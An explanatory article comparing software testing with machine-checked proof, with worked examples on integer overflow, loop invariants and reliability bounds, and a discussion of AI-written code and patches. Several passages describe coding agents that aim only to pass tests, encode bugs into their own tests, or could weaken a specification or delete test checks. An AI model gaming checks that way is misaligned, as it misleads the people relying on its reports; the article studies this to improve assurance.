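# Formal verification and testing as assurance for machine-written software

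## What do a test and a proof each show about a program?

Software testing and formal verification are the two main ways to check by machine whether a program does what it should. Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and checks each output. Formal verification proves a theorem about the program, and a separate program checks the proof. Programmers have tested software for as long as they have written it, while formal verification has remained a specialty. Both matter more now that AI systems write a large share of new code, because people cannot read all of it and have to rely on automated checks.

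Tests and proofs both need something to check the program against. The intent behind a piece of software is whatever the people who ask for it want it to do, written down or not. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) shows how easily the two can differ, using a request to remove the duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader would keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another would remove every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. Both readings fit the request, but a specification settles on one of them, and only the person who made the request can say whether it is the right one.

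### Testing the larger of two numbers

A test consists of an input and an oracle, the rule or reference that decides whether the output is right. A test suite is a set of tests that runs automatically, typically after every change to the code. Often the oracle is an answer that somebody worked out beforehand. Property-based testing replaces that answer with a general rule, and a tool generates the inputs. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* uses sorting as its example: an ordinary test checks that 1, 3, 2 comes out as 1, 2, 3, whereas a property-based test feeds in thousands of random lists and checks each time that no element of the result is larger than the one after it. Fuzzing also runs a program on many generated inputs, but usually checks only that the program doesn't crash.

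A programmer tests a function that should return the larger of two signed 32-bit whole numbers, *a* and *b*. Given (3, 5), it returns 5, as expected, but a program that ignores *a* and always returns *b* passes the same test. Adding the pair (5, 3) exposes that mistake. A program that returns *a* if *a* − *b* is greater than zero and *b* otherwise passes both tests, but it is still wrong for some pairs. A signed 32-bit number cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and in a language such as Java a result beyond that limit wraps round to the negative end of the range. With *a* = 2,000,000,000 and *b* = −2,000,000,000, the difference should be 4,000,000,000, but the machine computes −294,967,296 and the function returns *b*. About a quarter of all possible pairs trigger this fault. A property-based test that draws numbers evenly from the whole range would find it within a few tries, but tests using only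 small, hand-picked numbers never would.

Testing every pair to settle the matter would take roughly 585 years at a billion tests a second. Each number has 2³² possible values, so there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, or about 18 billion billion.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) did a similar calculation in *Notes on Structured Programming* for a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so every one had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

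Dijkstra's remark is slightly too strong as it stands. He was writing about testing a mechanism as a black box, from its inputs and outputs alone. Hillel Wayne's *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has few enough possible inputs, testing it on all of them amounts to a proof. It also notes that tests can complete a proof, since one test per class is enough once someone has shown that the function must treat all inputs in each class alike. A passing suite can also be good statistical evidence, depending on how its inputs were picked. But for the function above, and for nearly every program of practical interest, certainty about all inputs has to come from something other than running the program.

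### Proving it

Dijkstra's answer was to reason from the program's structure. Such a proof starts from a specification made up of a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs, and a postcondition, which states what will be true of the output whenever the precondition holds. A division routine in *Setup & Installation*, a teaching lab for the programming language Dafny, has the precondition that the divisor is not zero, and Dafny rejects any code that calls the routine without a provably nonzero divisor.

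The larger of two numbers exists for every pair, so that function needs no precondition. Its postcondition has two clauses: the result is at least as large as each input, and the result is one of the inputs. In a notation close to Dafny's, with *r* for the result:

```
method Larger(a: int32, b: int32) returns (r: int32)
  ensures r >= a && r >= b
  ensures r == a || r == b
{
  if a >= b { r := a; } else { r := b; }
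}
```

The proof follows the two branches of the program.

- If *a* ≥ *b*, the program returns *a*. The result is at least *a* because it equals *a*, at least *b* by the assumption of the case, and plainly one of the inputs.
- If *a* < *b*, the program returns *b*. The result is at least *b* because it equals *b*, larger than *a* by the assumption of the case, and again one of the inputs.

Every pair falls under exactly one of these cases, so a few lines of argument cover all 2⁶⁴ pairs. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so it also works for 64-bit numbers, where exhaustive testing would have to cover 2¹²⁸ pairs.

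A proof for either faulty program fails at an identifiable step. For the program that always returns *b*, the proof would have to show that *b* ≥ *a* for every pair, which is false for (5, 3). For the program that subtracts, it would have to show that *a* − *b* is greater than zero exactly when *a* is greater than *b*. That holds for ordinary integers but fails for 32-bit arithmetic that wraps round. A checker that models the machine's arithmetic therefore rejects the program, while one that assumes unlimited integers accepts it despite the bug. The accuracy of the checker's model is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the running program.

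Two kinds of tools do this work, automatic verifiers and proof assistants. Automatic verifiers such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for a subset of Ada) turn a program and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true for the program to meet its specification, and pass these to an automatic solver. For the function above, the obligations are the two cases written as formulas. According to Dafny's tutorial, the verifier also proves that a program terminates, except in loops that the programmer exempts, and that it never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array. With proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, a person or a program writes the proof, usually with automated help, and a small piece of code called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows the rules of the logic. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that industrial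 engineers rarely use such tools, because the proofs require rare expertise and a lot of work.

Automatic verifiers need no help with a function this small. The University of Maryland's *Dafny Basics* gives a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the same kind of two-part postcondition, and Dafny verifies it without an error. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, includes a slightly larger function that is meant to return the largest of four numbers but contains a mistake. In one of its nested comparisons, it compares the second number with the third instead of the fourth, so it returns 3 for the inputs 1, 3, 2, 4. The verifier reports that it cannot establish the postcondition and points to the line that returns the wrong value. A tester would have had to think of an ordering of the inputs that exposes the mistake, or generate enough inputs to include one.

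A failed proof is harder to interpret than a failed test. A failed test with a sound oracle gives the programmer an input on which the program goes wrong, but a failed proof may mean either that the program is wrong or that the solver missed a true fact. Wayne ran into both problems with a function that finds the element before a given item in a list. Dafny first found a real error, an attempt to read before the start of the list. After he fixed it, Dafny reported a problem with an empty list, a case that could not arise at that point, and he would have had to add hints for the proof to succeed. He therefore thinks that a little verification may produce nothing usable, whereas a little testing often finds a real bug.

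### What changes when a machine writes the code

Everything so far applies no matter who wrote the program. For most of the history of software, people wrote the code, and a colleague often read it before it went into use. AI coding agents, which write, run and revise files with little supervision, have made that arrangement harder to maintain.

The simplest reason is volume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that as of May 2026 the company's AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But more code means more to review, and Anthropic says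 that human review has become a new bottleneck. Claude now reviews proposed changes too, which helps, but a retrospective analysis found that automated review of every change would have caught only roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

Anthropic sells Claude and uses it unusually heavily, so the share of its code that is written by machine may not be typical. Code volume is also growing outside Anthropic. The company cites about a billion commits (recorded changes) on the code-hosting platform GitHub in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by mid-2026. Lahiri adds that machine-written code is harder to review line by line because it compiles, reads well and often passes a few tests even when it is subtly wrong.

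Having the model write the tests as well as the program reduces reviewers' work, but the tests can then miss the model's own misreading of the task. Suppose a model takes "the larger of two numbers" to mean the one further from zero. It writes a function that returns −7 for the pair (−7, 3) and a test that expects −7, so the test passes. Sion and April (2026) make the general point in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that if the builder misreads a specification, the program and tests based on that reading can agree with each other while both disagree with the specification. A proof would not catch this error either if the same model also wrote the formal specification, because it would prove that the function returns the number further from zero.

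Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how a model's tests change when it writes them after faulty code. They collected faulty solutions to small Python tasks, leaving out any that failed more than half of the reference tests, so that the remaining faults were fairly subtle. They then asked the model for tests, either after placing the faulty solution in the conversation as the model's own answer or in a fresh session with only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models showed the same pattern. Neither the number of tests nor the share of lines they exercised explained the gap, and the researchers suspect the cause is the tests' expected answers, known as oracles. The tasks were small and the models were not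 the strongest available, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found the same tendency by counting tests instead of faults. When models were given buggy code, only about 3% of the tests they wrote failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one. Many others did the reverse because they encoded the bug as expected behaviour.

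A program's author may also be aiming only to pass the tests, as an agent is when it works until they pass. If the only test is (3, 5), the correct program passes, but so does one that returns *b* and one that always returns 5. *SpecBench* (2026) tries to measure, on larger jobs, how far agents satisfy the tests without satisfying the specification. In a database task, for instance, the agent can see tests of each query feature separately, while hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. Every model could pass essentially all the visible tests on every task, and the benchmark uses the shortfall on the hidden ones as its measure. A shortfall need not mean deliberate cheating, since an agent that never made the features work together would show one too.

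Sion and April looked for both failures in a study of three small services with precise specifications, and found neither. The builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, produced programs that passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs, but its own tests were incomplete. One service used a key to prevent repeated payments. The builder correctly tied this key to the user but wrote no test of that behaviour, so a version that tied the key to the login session instead passed the whole suite. Across 46 planted faults, the builder's tests detected 85% on average. A second instance of the same model, which started from the specification in a fresh session and saw the code only afterwards, detected 95%. A verifier from another company did no better than the builder, but with only one pair of models, this is weak evidence about the value of using different ones. Missing tests matter most when somebody later changes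 the program, because behaviour that works today but has no test can stop working (a regression) without anyone noticing.

An author of this kind has fewer ways to get a wrong program accepted if it must also supply a proof. Kleppmann argues that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. The same holds for a model that is only trying to get past the check. But the checker cannot detect a specification that is too weak. If the model may also edit the specification, it could drop the second clause of the postcondition above, and a function that returns 2,147,483,647 for every pair of inputs would then have a valid proof.

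## How much does a passing test suite tell us?

A passing test suite lets us calculate an upper limit on how often the program fails in use, but only if the tests are drawn independently and at random from the inputs the program will receive in real use. Few suites meet that condition, but the calculation shows the most that testing can establish by itself.

### From passes to a failure rate

Let *p* be the chance that the program fails on an input drawn at random from real use. It passes one such test with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* of them in a row with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times. The larger *p* is, the less likely an unbroken run of passes becomes. To find the limit, set the probability of such a run to 5% and solve for *p*:

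```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/N
```

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small.

If a program passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is one in a thousand. A program that failed more often than that would pass all 3,000 less than one time in twenty. A 99% bound at the same rate requires about 4,600 passes. The program may well be much more reliable than the bound, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate a program used a hundred times a day would fail about once every ten days.

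For a program that runs continuously, we count hours instead of tests, and the bound after *T* hours without a failure is 3/*T* failures an hour. Demonstrating a target of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour therefore takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is the most often quoted requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, although the rule formally excludes software faults. They calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose systems just meet the target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

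Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA: a system with at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for a failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

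Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about the program and learns only from its record. If the program has run for *t* hours without failing, this observer should give it an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. The observer must therefore see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on another billion. Someone who already has good reason to trust the program needs less testing, but that reason can't come from testing. In one of their examples, a thousand hours of testing justifies expecting a million failure-free hours only if the tester more or less expected them already.

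The failure rate that testing can establish depends heavily on how long each test takes. A computer can run a simple function a million times a second, so passing 3 billion random tests takes 50 minutes and gives a bound of one failure in a billion calls. Butler and Finelli make the same point about a system that acts only once a month, which could be tested against their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight controller, however, acts ten times a second or more, so it needs a far lower failure rate per action to meet the same target per hour. It also uses most of its computer's capacity, which leaves little room to test it faster than real time.

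Littlewood and Strigini quote the airliner guidance of the time, which set no numerical target for software errors because no method gave a figure that anyone could trust. Britain's nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however well it was built. Testing can support a claim of that size with only 30,000 random demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

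### When the bound lapses

The *p* in the formula applies to one program under one pattern of use. Suppose a faulty login page accepts one particular 64-bit number as the password to every account. Random tests and honest users will almost never enter that number, so the bound holds for them, but an attacker who learns it gets in every time.

A fault in Servo, a web browser engine, shows how this happens in practice. *DeepTest*, by Fakhoury, Chakraborty and colleagues, describes a Microsoft system in which AI agents infer what software should do and write tests for it. One of those tests showed that Servo stored cookies for numerical addresses under only the last two parts of the address, so 192.168.0.1 and 10.0.0.1 shared the same storage. Because that storage has a size limit, a server at one address could fill it and push out the other's cookies. This would happen only by coincidence in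 ordinary browsing, but a hostile server could do it deliberately.

The way people use software can also change without anyone trying to break it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. The faulty function that compares two numbers by subtracting them would work well for a shop that records small sums, but it would start to fail if a bank used it for much larger ones.

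A change to the code also ends the guarantee, even when the change is a fix. Littlewood and Strigini object to the assumption, common to most models of how software improves under testing, that repairs work. They argue that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. Rerunning the same 3,000 tests doesn't fully restore the bound if programmers used the failures to guide their repairs, because the program has then been fitted to those tests. The repaired program needs a new sample of tests, and so does code that an agent has revised until the suite passes.

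Long periods of testing and repair also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of execution.

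### Coverage and mutation score

Most test suites are not random samples of possible inputs. Programmers write tests for inputs that seem important or likely to cause trouble. This may find faults better than random testing, but passing 3,000 such tests doesn't show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, or below any other figure. Developers judge these suites by how thoroughly they exercise the code.

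Line coverage is the share of the program's lines that run at least once during the tests. A line that never runs could contain any mistake, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is weaker evidence, because tests can run a faulty line and still pass. For example, the tests with the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) run every line of the faulty subtracting function, and both pass.

Mutation testing measures whether the suite would detect a fault. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test. An example is the correct function, which returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b* and *b* otherwise, with the same two tests.

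- Changing ≥ to ≤ gives a mutant that returns 3 for both pairs, so the tests catch it.
- Replacing the comparison with *a* − *b* > 0 gives a mutant that survives both tests. The tester now knows to add a pair of numbers that are very far apart.
- Changing ≥ to > makes no difference, because the two versions part ways only when *a* and *b* are equal, and then either answer is right. No test can catch this mutant, so somebody has to spot it and leave it out of the count.

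In Sion and April's study, the builder's own tests achieved a score of this kind by detecting 85% of the planted faults. Such a score depends on which faults the tool plants. A suite may catch every swapped operator and still miss a requirement that the programmer forgot, because small changes to existing code don't resemble missing code.

Both measures also depend on the checks inside the tests, though coverage depends on them less. DeepTest's agents wrote 50 tests for one component of MSQuic, Microsoft's implementation of the network protocol QUIC, and these covered 99.41% of the component's lines. Of the 50 tests, 23 compare the component's behaviour with published standards, but deleting all those comparisons would not change the coverage.

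### Where the right answers come from

Fakhoury and colleagues write that a test suite is only as good as its oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that decision when nobody has worked out the answer beforehand. It gets worse as tests become easier to generate, because a tool can produce millions of inputs and something still has to judge each result. Butler and Finelli observed in 1993 that judging the results often makes a test take much longer than running the program in real time.

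Fuzzing works well for finding crashes because a crash is easy to recognize as a fault, but many faults don't cause one. For example, the QUIC standard requires each side of a new connection to compare an identifier it receives with one from an earlier message. MSQuic checked that the identifier was present but never compared its value. The omission caused no crash or obvious malfunction, and DeepTest found it only by matching the sentence in the standard to the code that should have implemented it.

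Several kinds of test, including property-based testing, work without a known answer. Keefer (2026) gives examples in *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, a talk for the testing company Antithesis. One test picks a random size limit between 1 and 100 for a user registry, fills the registry with made-up users and checks that it rejects one more. When an input fails the test, the tool searches for a simpler one that also fails. Given the false claim that no list has three equal elements in a row, it returns the list 0, 0, 0, which a programmer or a coding agent can act on immediately.

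Another of Keefer's tests converts a user's record to text, converts the text back to a record, and checks that the result matches the original. The tester doesn't need to know what the text should look like. But the test would also pass if both conversion functions returned their input unchanged.

Differential testing runs the same inputs through two programs that should agree, and any disagreement means that at least one is wrong. Keefer asked a language model for a fast program that packs items into containers of a fixed size, and got one that only approximates the best packing. Keefer then wrote a test that compares the fast program with a reference program on random sets of up to 15 items. Several packings are often equally good, so such a test should compare the number of containers and ignore which item went where.

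The test uses the reference program as its oracle, so it misses any fault that both programs share. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults were unrelated. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for anyone to handle. Two programs from the same language model may well share even more faults, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do, because its programmers were human.

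Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, swapping two numbers must not change which is larger. That relation catches the program that always returns *b*, since it gives 5 for (3, 5) and 3 for (5, 3). It misses the subtracting program, which wrongly returns −2,000,000,000 when given 2,000,000,000 and −2,000,000,000 in either order. A second relation, that raising one of the numbers must never lower the result, catches this fault. With *b* at −2,000,000,000, the program returns 0 when *a* is 0, but −2,000,000,000 when *a* goes up to 2,000,000,000. A program that always returns 5 satisfies both relations, so the tester still needs to work out a few answers in advance.

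Language models can write tests with expected answers, but those tests also need checking. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) asked programming experts to review model-written tests for 300 Python samples. The experts judged 21% of the tests correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete. Faulty tests can also reject good programs. Of the programs that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests that junior experts had written. The study used DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, with a simple prompt, and current models probably do better. But the finding that most of the correct tests were incomplete fits Sion and April's results for a much newer model.

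### The system that actually runs

Testing has an advantage over a proof about source code because it exercises the real program, together with the compiler that built it, the libraries it calls, the operating system and the hardware. A fault in any of these can make a test fail, even if the test's author never suspected it. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, and that description may not match the real thing.

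This benefit requires testing the system that will really run. Many suites replace the database or the network with a simple stand-in, or run on a developer's laptop instead of the machine where the software will be used. Those tests can't detect faults in the parts they leave out.

A fault in a library can stay hidden until something depends on the faulty behavior. DeepTest found one in mimalloc, Microsoft's memory allocator. One of mimalloc's functions is supposed to return memory that starts at a multiple of a number the program specifies, but in some cases the memory it returned didn't. The memory was still usable, so nothing crashed. The fault would matter only if the program later ran instructions that rely on the alignment. A test of the whole program could reveal the fault, but only if it reached those instructions.

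### Machine-written patches that pass and are wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the report and the code and has to write a patch (a code change) that solves the problem. The patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025 and ran them against stronger tests.

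OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote those tests in two stages. In the first, it wrote tests from the problem report, the project's own fix and its existing tests. It then loosened any that depended on incidental details of the fix, such as the exact wording of an error message. In the second, an analysis tool picked out the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model wrote more tests for the lines that had not yet run.

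In the second stage, the model wrote mutants that were whole versions of the fix, rather than the usual copies with a swapped operator. Each looked plausible and passed the original tests but contained a subtle mistake. Language models voted on whether each version was relevant to the problem and whether it behaved differently from the correct fix. If a wrong version passed all the tests so far, the model wrote an adversarial test to reject it. If a version equivalent to the fix failed a test, the model relaxed that test.

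The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%. In one task for the web framework Django, the patch had to give a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used only a text password. Twenty-five patches that didn't convert the password to text passed that test but failed the new one, which used a number.

The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which took it from first place to fifth, and the former runner-up took the lead with 65.4%. All 30 agents changed position, but that count overstates the change because the scores were close together. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected only 105 patches and still moved 24 agents. The correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when the order stays the same, is a better measure of the change. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and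 0.82 for SWE-ABS.

SWE-ABS also directly compares coverage with mutation. The model's first batch of tests rejected at least one patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this to 198, and adding the tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. Most of the gain came from checking behaviour more closely in code that the tests already ran.

Some of the new tests were faulty and could reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the tests required some peculiarity of the project's own fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15% of all the patches. The benchmarks' own tests were no better for harder tasks. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult benchmark, the average score fell by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench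 Verified. The method needs a correct fix to start from, which a team building something new doesn't have. Attempts at proof have also exposed wrong patches by turning up inputs on which they fail.

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, compared test results with human judgement. They had three language models try to reproduce each of 212 small changes from the history of eight open-source C projects, using the change's description. They ran the project's test suite where there was one, and two doctoral students inspected every patch.

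GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did best. Of its 143 patches that compiled and had a test suite to run against, 124 passed, or 87%. Of all 212 of its patches, including those that didn't compile or had no suite, the inspectors judged only 69 correct, or 33%. Sixty of the correct patches came from the seven projects with test suites, so at least 64 of the 124 that passed must have been wrong. The gap was widest for FFmpeg, a large program for processing audio and video. All 56 patches that went through its suite passed, but the inspectors judged only 10 of the project's 75 patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 must have been wrong.

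The main reason is that many of the original changes had come without a test for the problem they solved, so the suite could show only that nothing else had broken. A patch that changes nothing would pass such a suite, and GPT-4o returned the code unchanged for eight of the FFmpeg tasks.

The inspectors were fallible. They counted ten correct patches for Bison, a parser generator, but only five had passed its test suite and four had no suite to run, so at least one patch they approved must have failed its tests or not compiled. Errors on that scale would not close the gap for FFmpeg.

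We can infer little about current agents from the success rates themselves, because the other two models were small enough to run on a laptop, and all three had one attempt at each task and couldn't try out their code. Better models write fewer wrong patches, so a pass is stronger evidence that a patch is correct, even with the same suite. Suppose a suite catches 80% of wrong patches. If a model is right half the time, 50 patches in 100 are wrong and 10 of those pass, so one pass in six is a mistake. If it is right 95% of the time, only one wrong patch in 100 patches passes, and about one pass in a hundred is a mistake.

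The calculation assumes that the suite catches the same share of mistakes whoever makes them. But an agent that revises its work until the tests pass has already removed the mistakes the suite can catch, so the remaining ones are mostly those it can't. An agent that can edit the tests can also remove the checks.

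## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and what must still be trusted?

A machine-checked proof covers every input, so an agent's mistakes can't go undetected because no test tried the right one. If a verified program still violates its specification, the fault must be in the trusted base, meaning the components the proof assumes are correct.

### From a program to proof obligations

The Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}, is the usual notation for what a proof establishes, where P is the precondition, C is the program and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes. It doesn't cover runs that start with P false, so a division routine whose precondition rules out dividing by zero may do anything when asked to divide by zero.

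A proof of partial correctness shows that Q holds if C finishes, without showing that C does finish. A proof of total correctness shows both. The gap between the two can be enormous, as in this program:

```
{ n ≥ 1 }
while n ≠ 1 {
  if n is even { n := n / 2 } else { n := 3n + 1 }
}
{ n = 1 }
```

The loop stops only when *n* is 1, so partial correctness takes one line to prove. Total correctness also requires the loop to stop for every starting number. This is the Collatz conjecture, a problem nearly a century old, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Dafny requires a termination proof by default, so it would reject the program. Even total correctness does not limit running time, so a program that finishes after a thousand years still satisfies it.

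A verifier proves a triple by working backwards from the postcondition. If *i* ≤ 10 must be true after the assignment *i* := *i* + 1, then *i* + 1 ≤ 10 must be true before it. In general, the verifier takes the condition wanted after an assignment and replaces the variable with the assigned expression to get the condition needed before it. At a branch, the verifier does this for each side. When it reaches the top of the program, it has a formula that must be true there, and the proof obligation is to show that the precondition implies this formula.

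This method does not work on a loop, because nobody knows in advance how many times the loop will run. Whoever writes the program therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and after every pass. The program below finds the largest number in an array, whose positions are numbered from zero. It is again in a notation close to Dafny's, where `requires` marks a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition.

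```
method Largest(s: array<int32>) returns (m: int32)
  requires s.Length >= 1
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < s.Length ==> m >= s[k]
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < s.Length && m == s[k]
{
  m := s[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < s.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= s.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> m >= s[k]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && m == s[k]
  {
    if s[i] > m { m := s[i]; }
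    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

In words, the invariant is that *m* is the largest of the first *i* numbers. The verifier turns the loop into these obligations:

- Before the first pass, *i* is 1 and *m* is the first number, which is the largest of the first one. The array has a first number because of the precondition.
- If the invariant holds before a pass, it holds after it. When the next number is larger than *m*, it is also larger than everything before it, and it becomes the new *m*. Otherwise *m* stays as it is. Either way, *m* is now the largest of the first *i* + 1 numbers, and *i* goes up by one to match.
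- When the loop stops, *i* is at least the array's length. The invariant also limits *i* to at most that length, so the two are equal, and "the largest of the first *i* numbers" means the largest of them all.
- The loop does stop, because the length minus *i* falls by one on every pass and never goes below zero.
- Every read from the array is at a position that exists.

The obligations also help locate mistakes. Suppose the programmer writes the loop condition as *i* < *s*.Length − 1, so that the program never reads the last number. The first two obligations still hold, but the third fails, because the loop can now stop with *i* one short of the length.

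Nobody has to trust the invariant. If it is false, one of the first two obligations fails. If it is true but too weak, the verifier can't establish the postcondition and rejects the program even if it is correct. A language model can therefore guess at invariants until one works, because a bad guess can't get a wrong program accepted. A person still has to read the lines marked `requires` and `ensures`, because they define what is being proved.

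In an automatic verifier such as Dafny, a solver checks each proof obligation by searching for values that would make it false. If the solver can show that no such values exist, the obligation holds. Users have to trust both the solver and the program that generates the obligations, and both are large.

Proof assistants reduce what users have to trust by separating finding a proof from checking it. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* describes the two levels in Lean. A large, extensible part translates what a person or a model writes into a minimal logical language, and the kernel checks only that translation. A mistake in the large part is normally harmless, because the kernel rejects the faulty proof it produces.

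### A true theorem about the wrong numbers

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range in which it could be. If the range runs from position *lo* to position *hi*, the program looks next at the midpoint, (*lo* + *hi*)/2, rounded down. The search depends on the midpoint lying between *lo* and *hi*, which is easy to prove for ordinary integers:

```
lo ≤ hi
2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi
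lo ≤ (lo + hi)/2 ≤ hi
```

Rounding down can't take the midpoint below *lo*, because *lo* is a whole number.

The theorem is true, but the program can still fail. If *lo* is 1.5 billion and *hi* is 2 billion, their sum of 3.5 billion wraps round to −794,967,296 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the midpoint is −397,483,648, which is not a valid array index. A Java program would stop with an error, and a C program might read from some other part of memory.

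Tests could easily miss this fault, because the sum overflows only if *hi* is at least 2³⁰, which takes an array of more than a billion entries. A verifier that models machine integers catches it without needing an array. For each addition, it generates an extra obligation to prove that the result fits in the integer type. Here it must prove that *lo* + *hi* is at most 2,147,483,647, given only that 0 ≤ *lo* ≤ *hi* ≤ 2,147,483,647. The proof fails, and the solver can return the pair above as a counterexample. If a verifier models the wrapping instead, it accepts the addition but can't prove that *lo* is no larger than the midpoint.

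The standard repair is to compute *lo* + (*hi* − *lo*)/2. Since neither position is negative, the difference and the result are both at most *hi*, so nothing overflows. The formula can fail if the numbers can be negative. With *lo* at −2 billion and *hi* at 2 billion, for example, the subtraction overflows, as it did in the function that compared two numbers by subtracting them. The verifier accepts the repair only if the precondition rules out such numbers.

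A similar mismatch between a function's definition and its compiled code was found in Lean itself. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a function that extracts part of a text. When a program requested one byte at an extremely large position, the logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. The company's researchers used the definition to prove that the result was empty and the compiled code to prove that it wasn't.

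Any statement follows from a contradiction like this one. Suppose someone has proved both A and not-A. Then "A or Fermat's Last Theorem" follows from A, and not-A rules out A, which leaves Fermat's Last Theorem. The researchers obtained a proof of the theorem that fits in a screenshot, and Lean accepted it.

The proof relied on `native_decide`, a Lean feature that lets a proof cite the result of running compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. The kernel's rules were not at fault. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind any theorem, and for this one it listed an extra axiom from `native_decide` beside the three standard ones, so anyone who ran it would have seen that the proof depended on more than the kernel. Lean's developers corrected the function within five days.

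### What a user of a proved program relies on

In early 2026, an AI model with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a C data-compression library, into Lean and then proved the translation correct "for every possible input", according to a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026). Slides from Lean (2026) show one of the theorems, which states that for any compression level and output limit, compressing and then decompressing data no larger than the limit gives back exactly the original.

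Someone who counts on this theorem to keep files intact still has to trust six other things:

- the checker, which must reject every invalid proof
- the specification, since this theorem has the same gap as Keefer's round-trip test and would hold for functions that do nothing
- the model of the language and the hardware, in which memory never runs out and chips never fail
- the compiler, which turns the proved source code into the instructions that run
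- the unverified code at the boundary, such as whatever reads a file from disk and passes its contents to the compressor
- any assumption or unfinished proof left in the source

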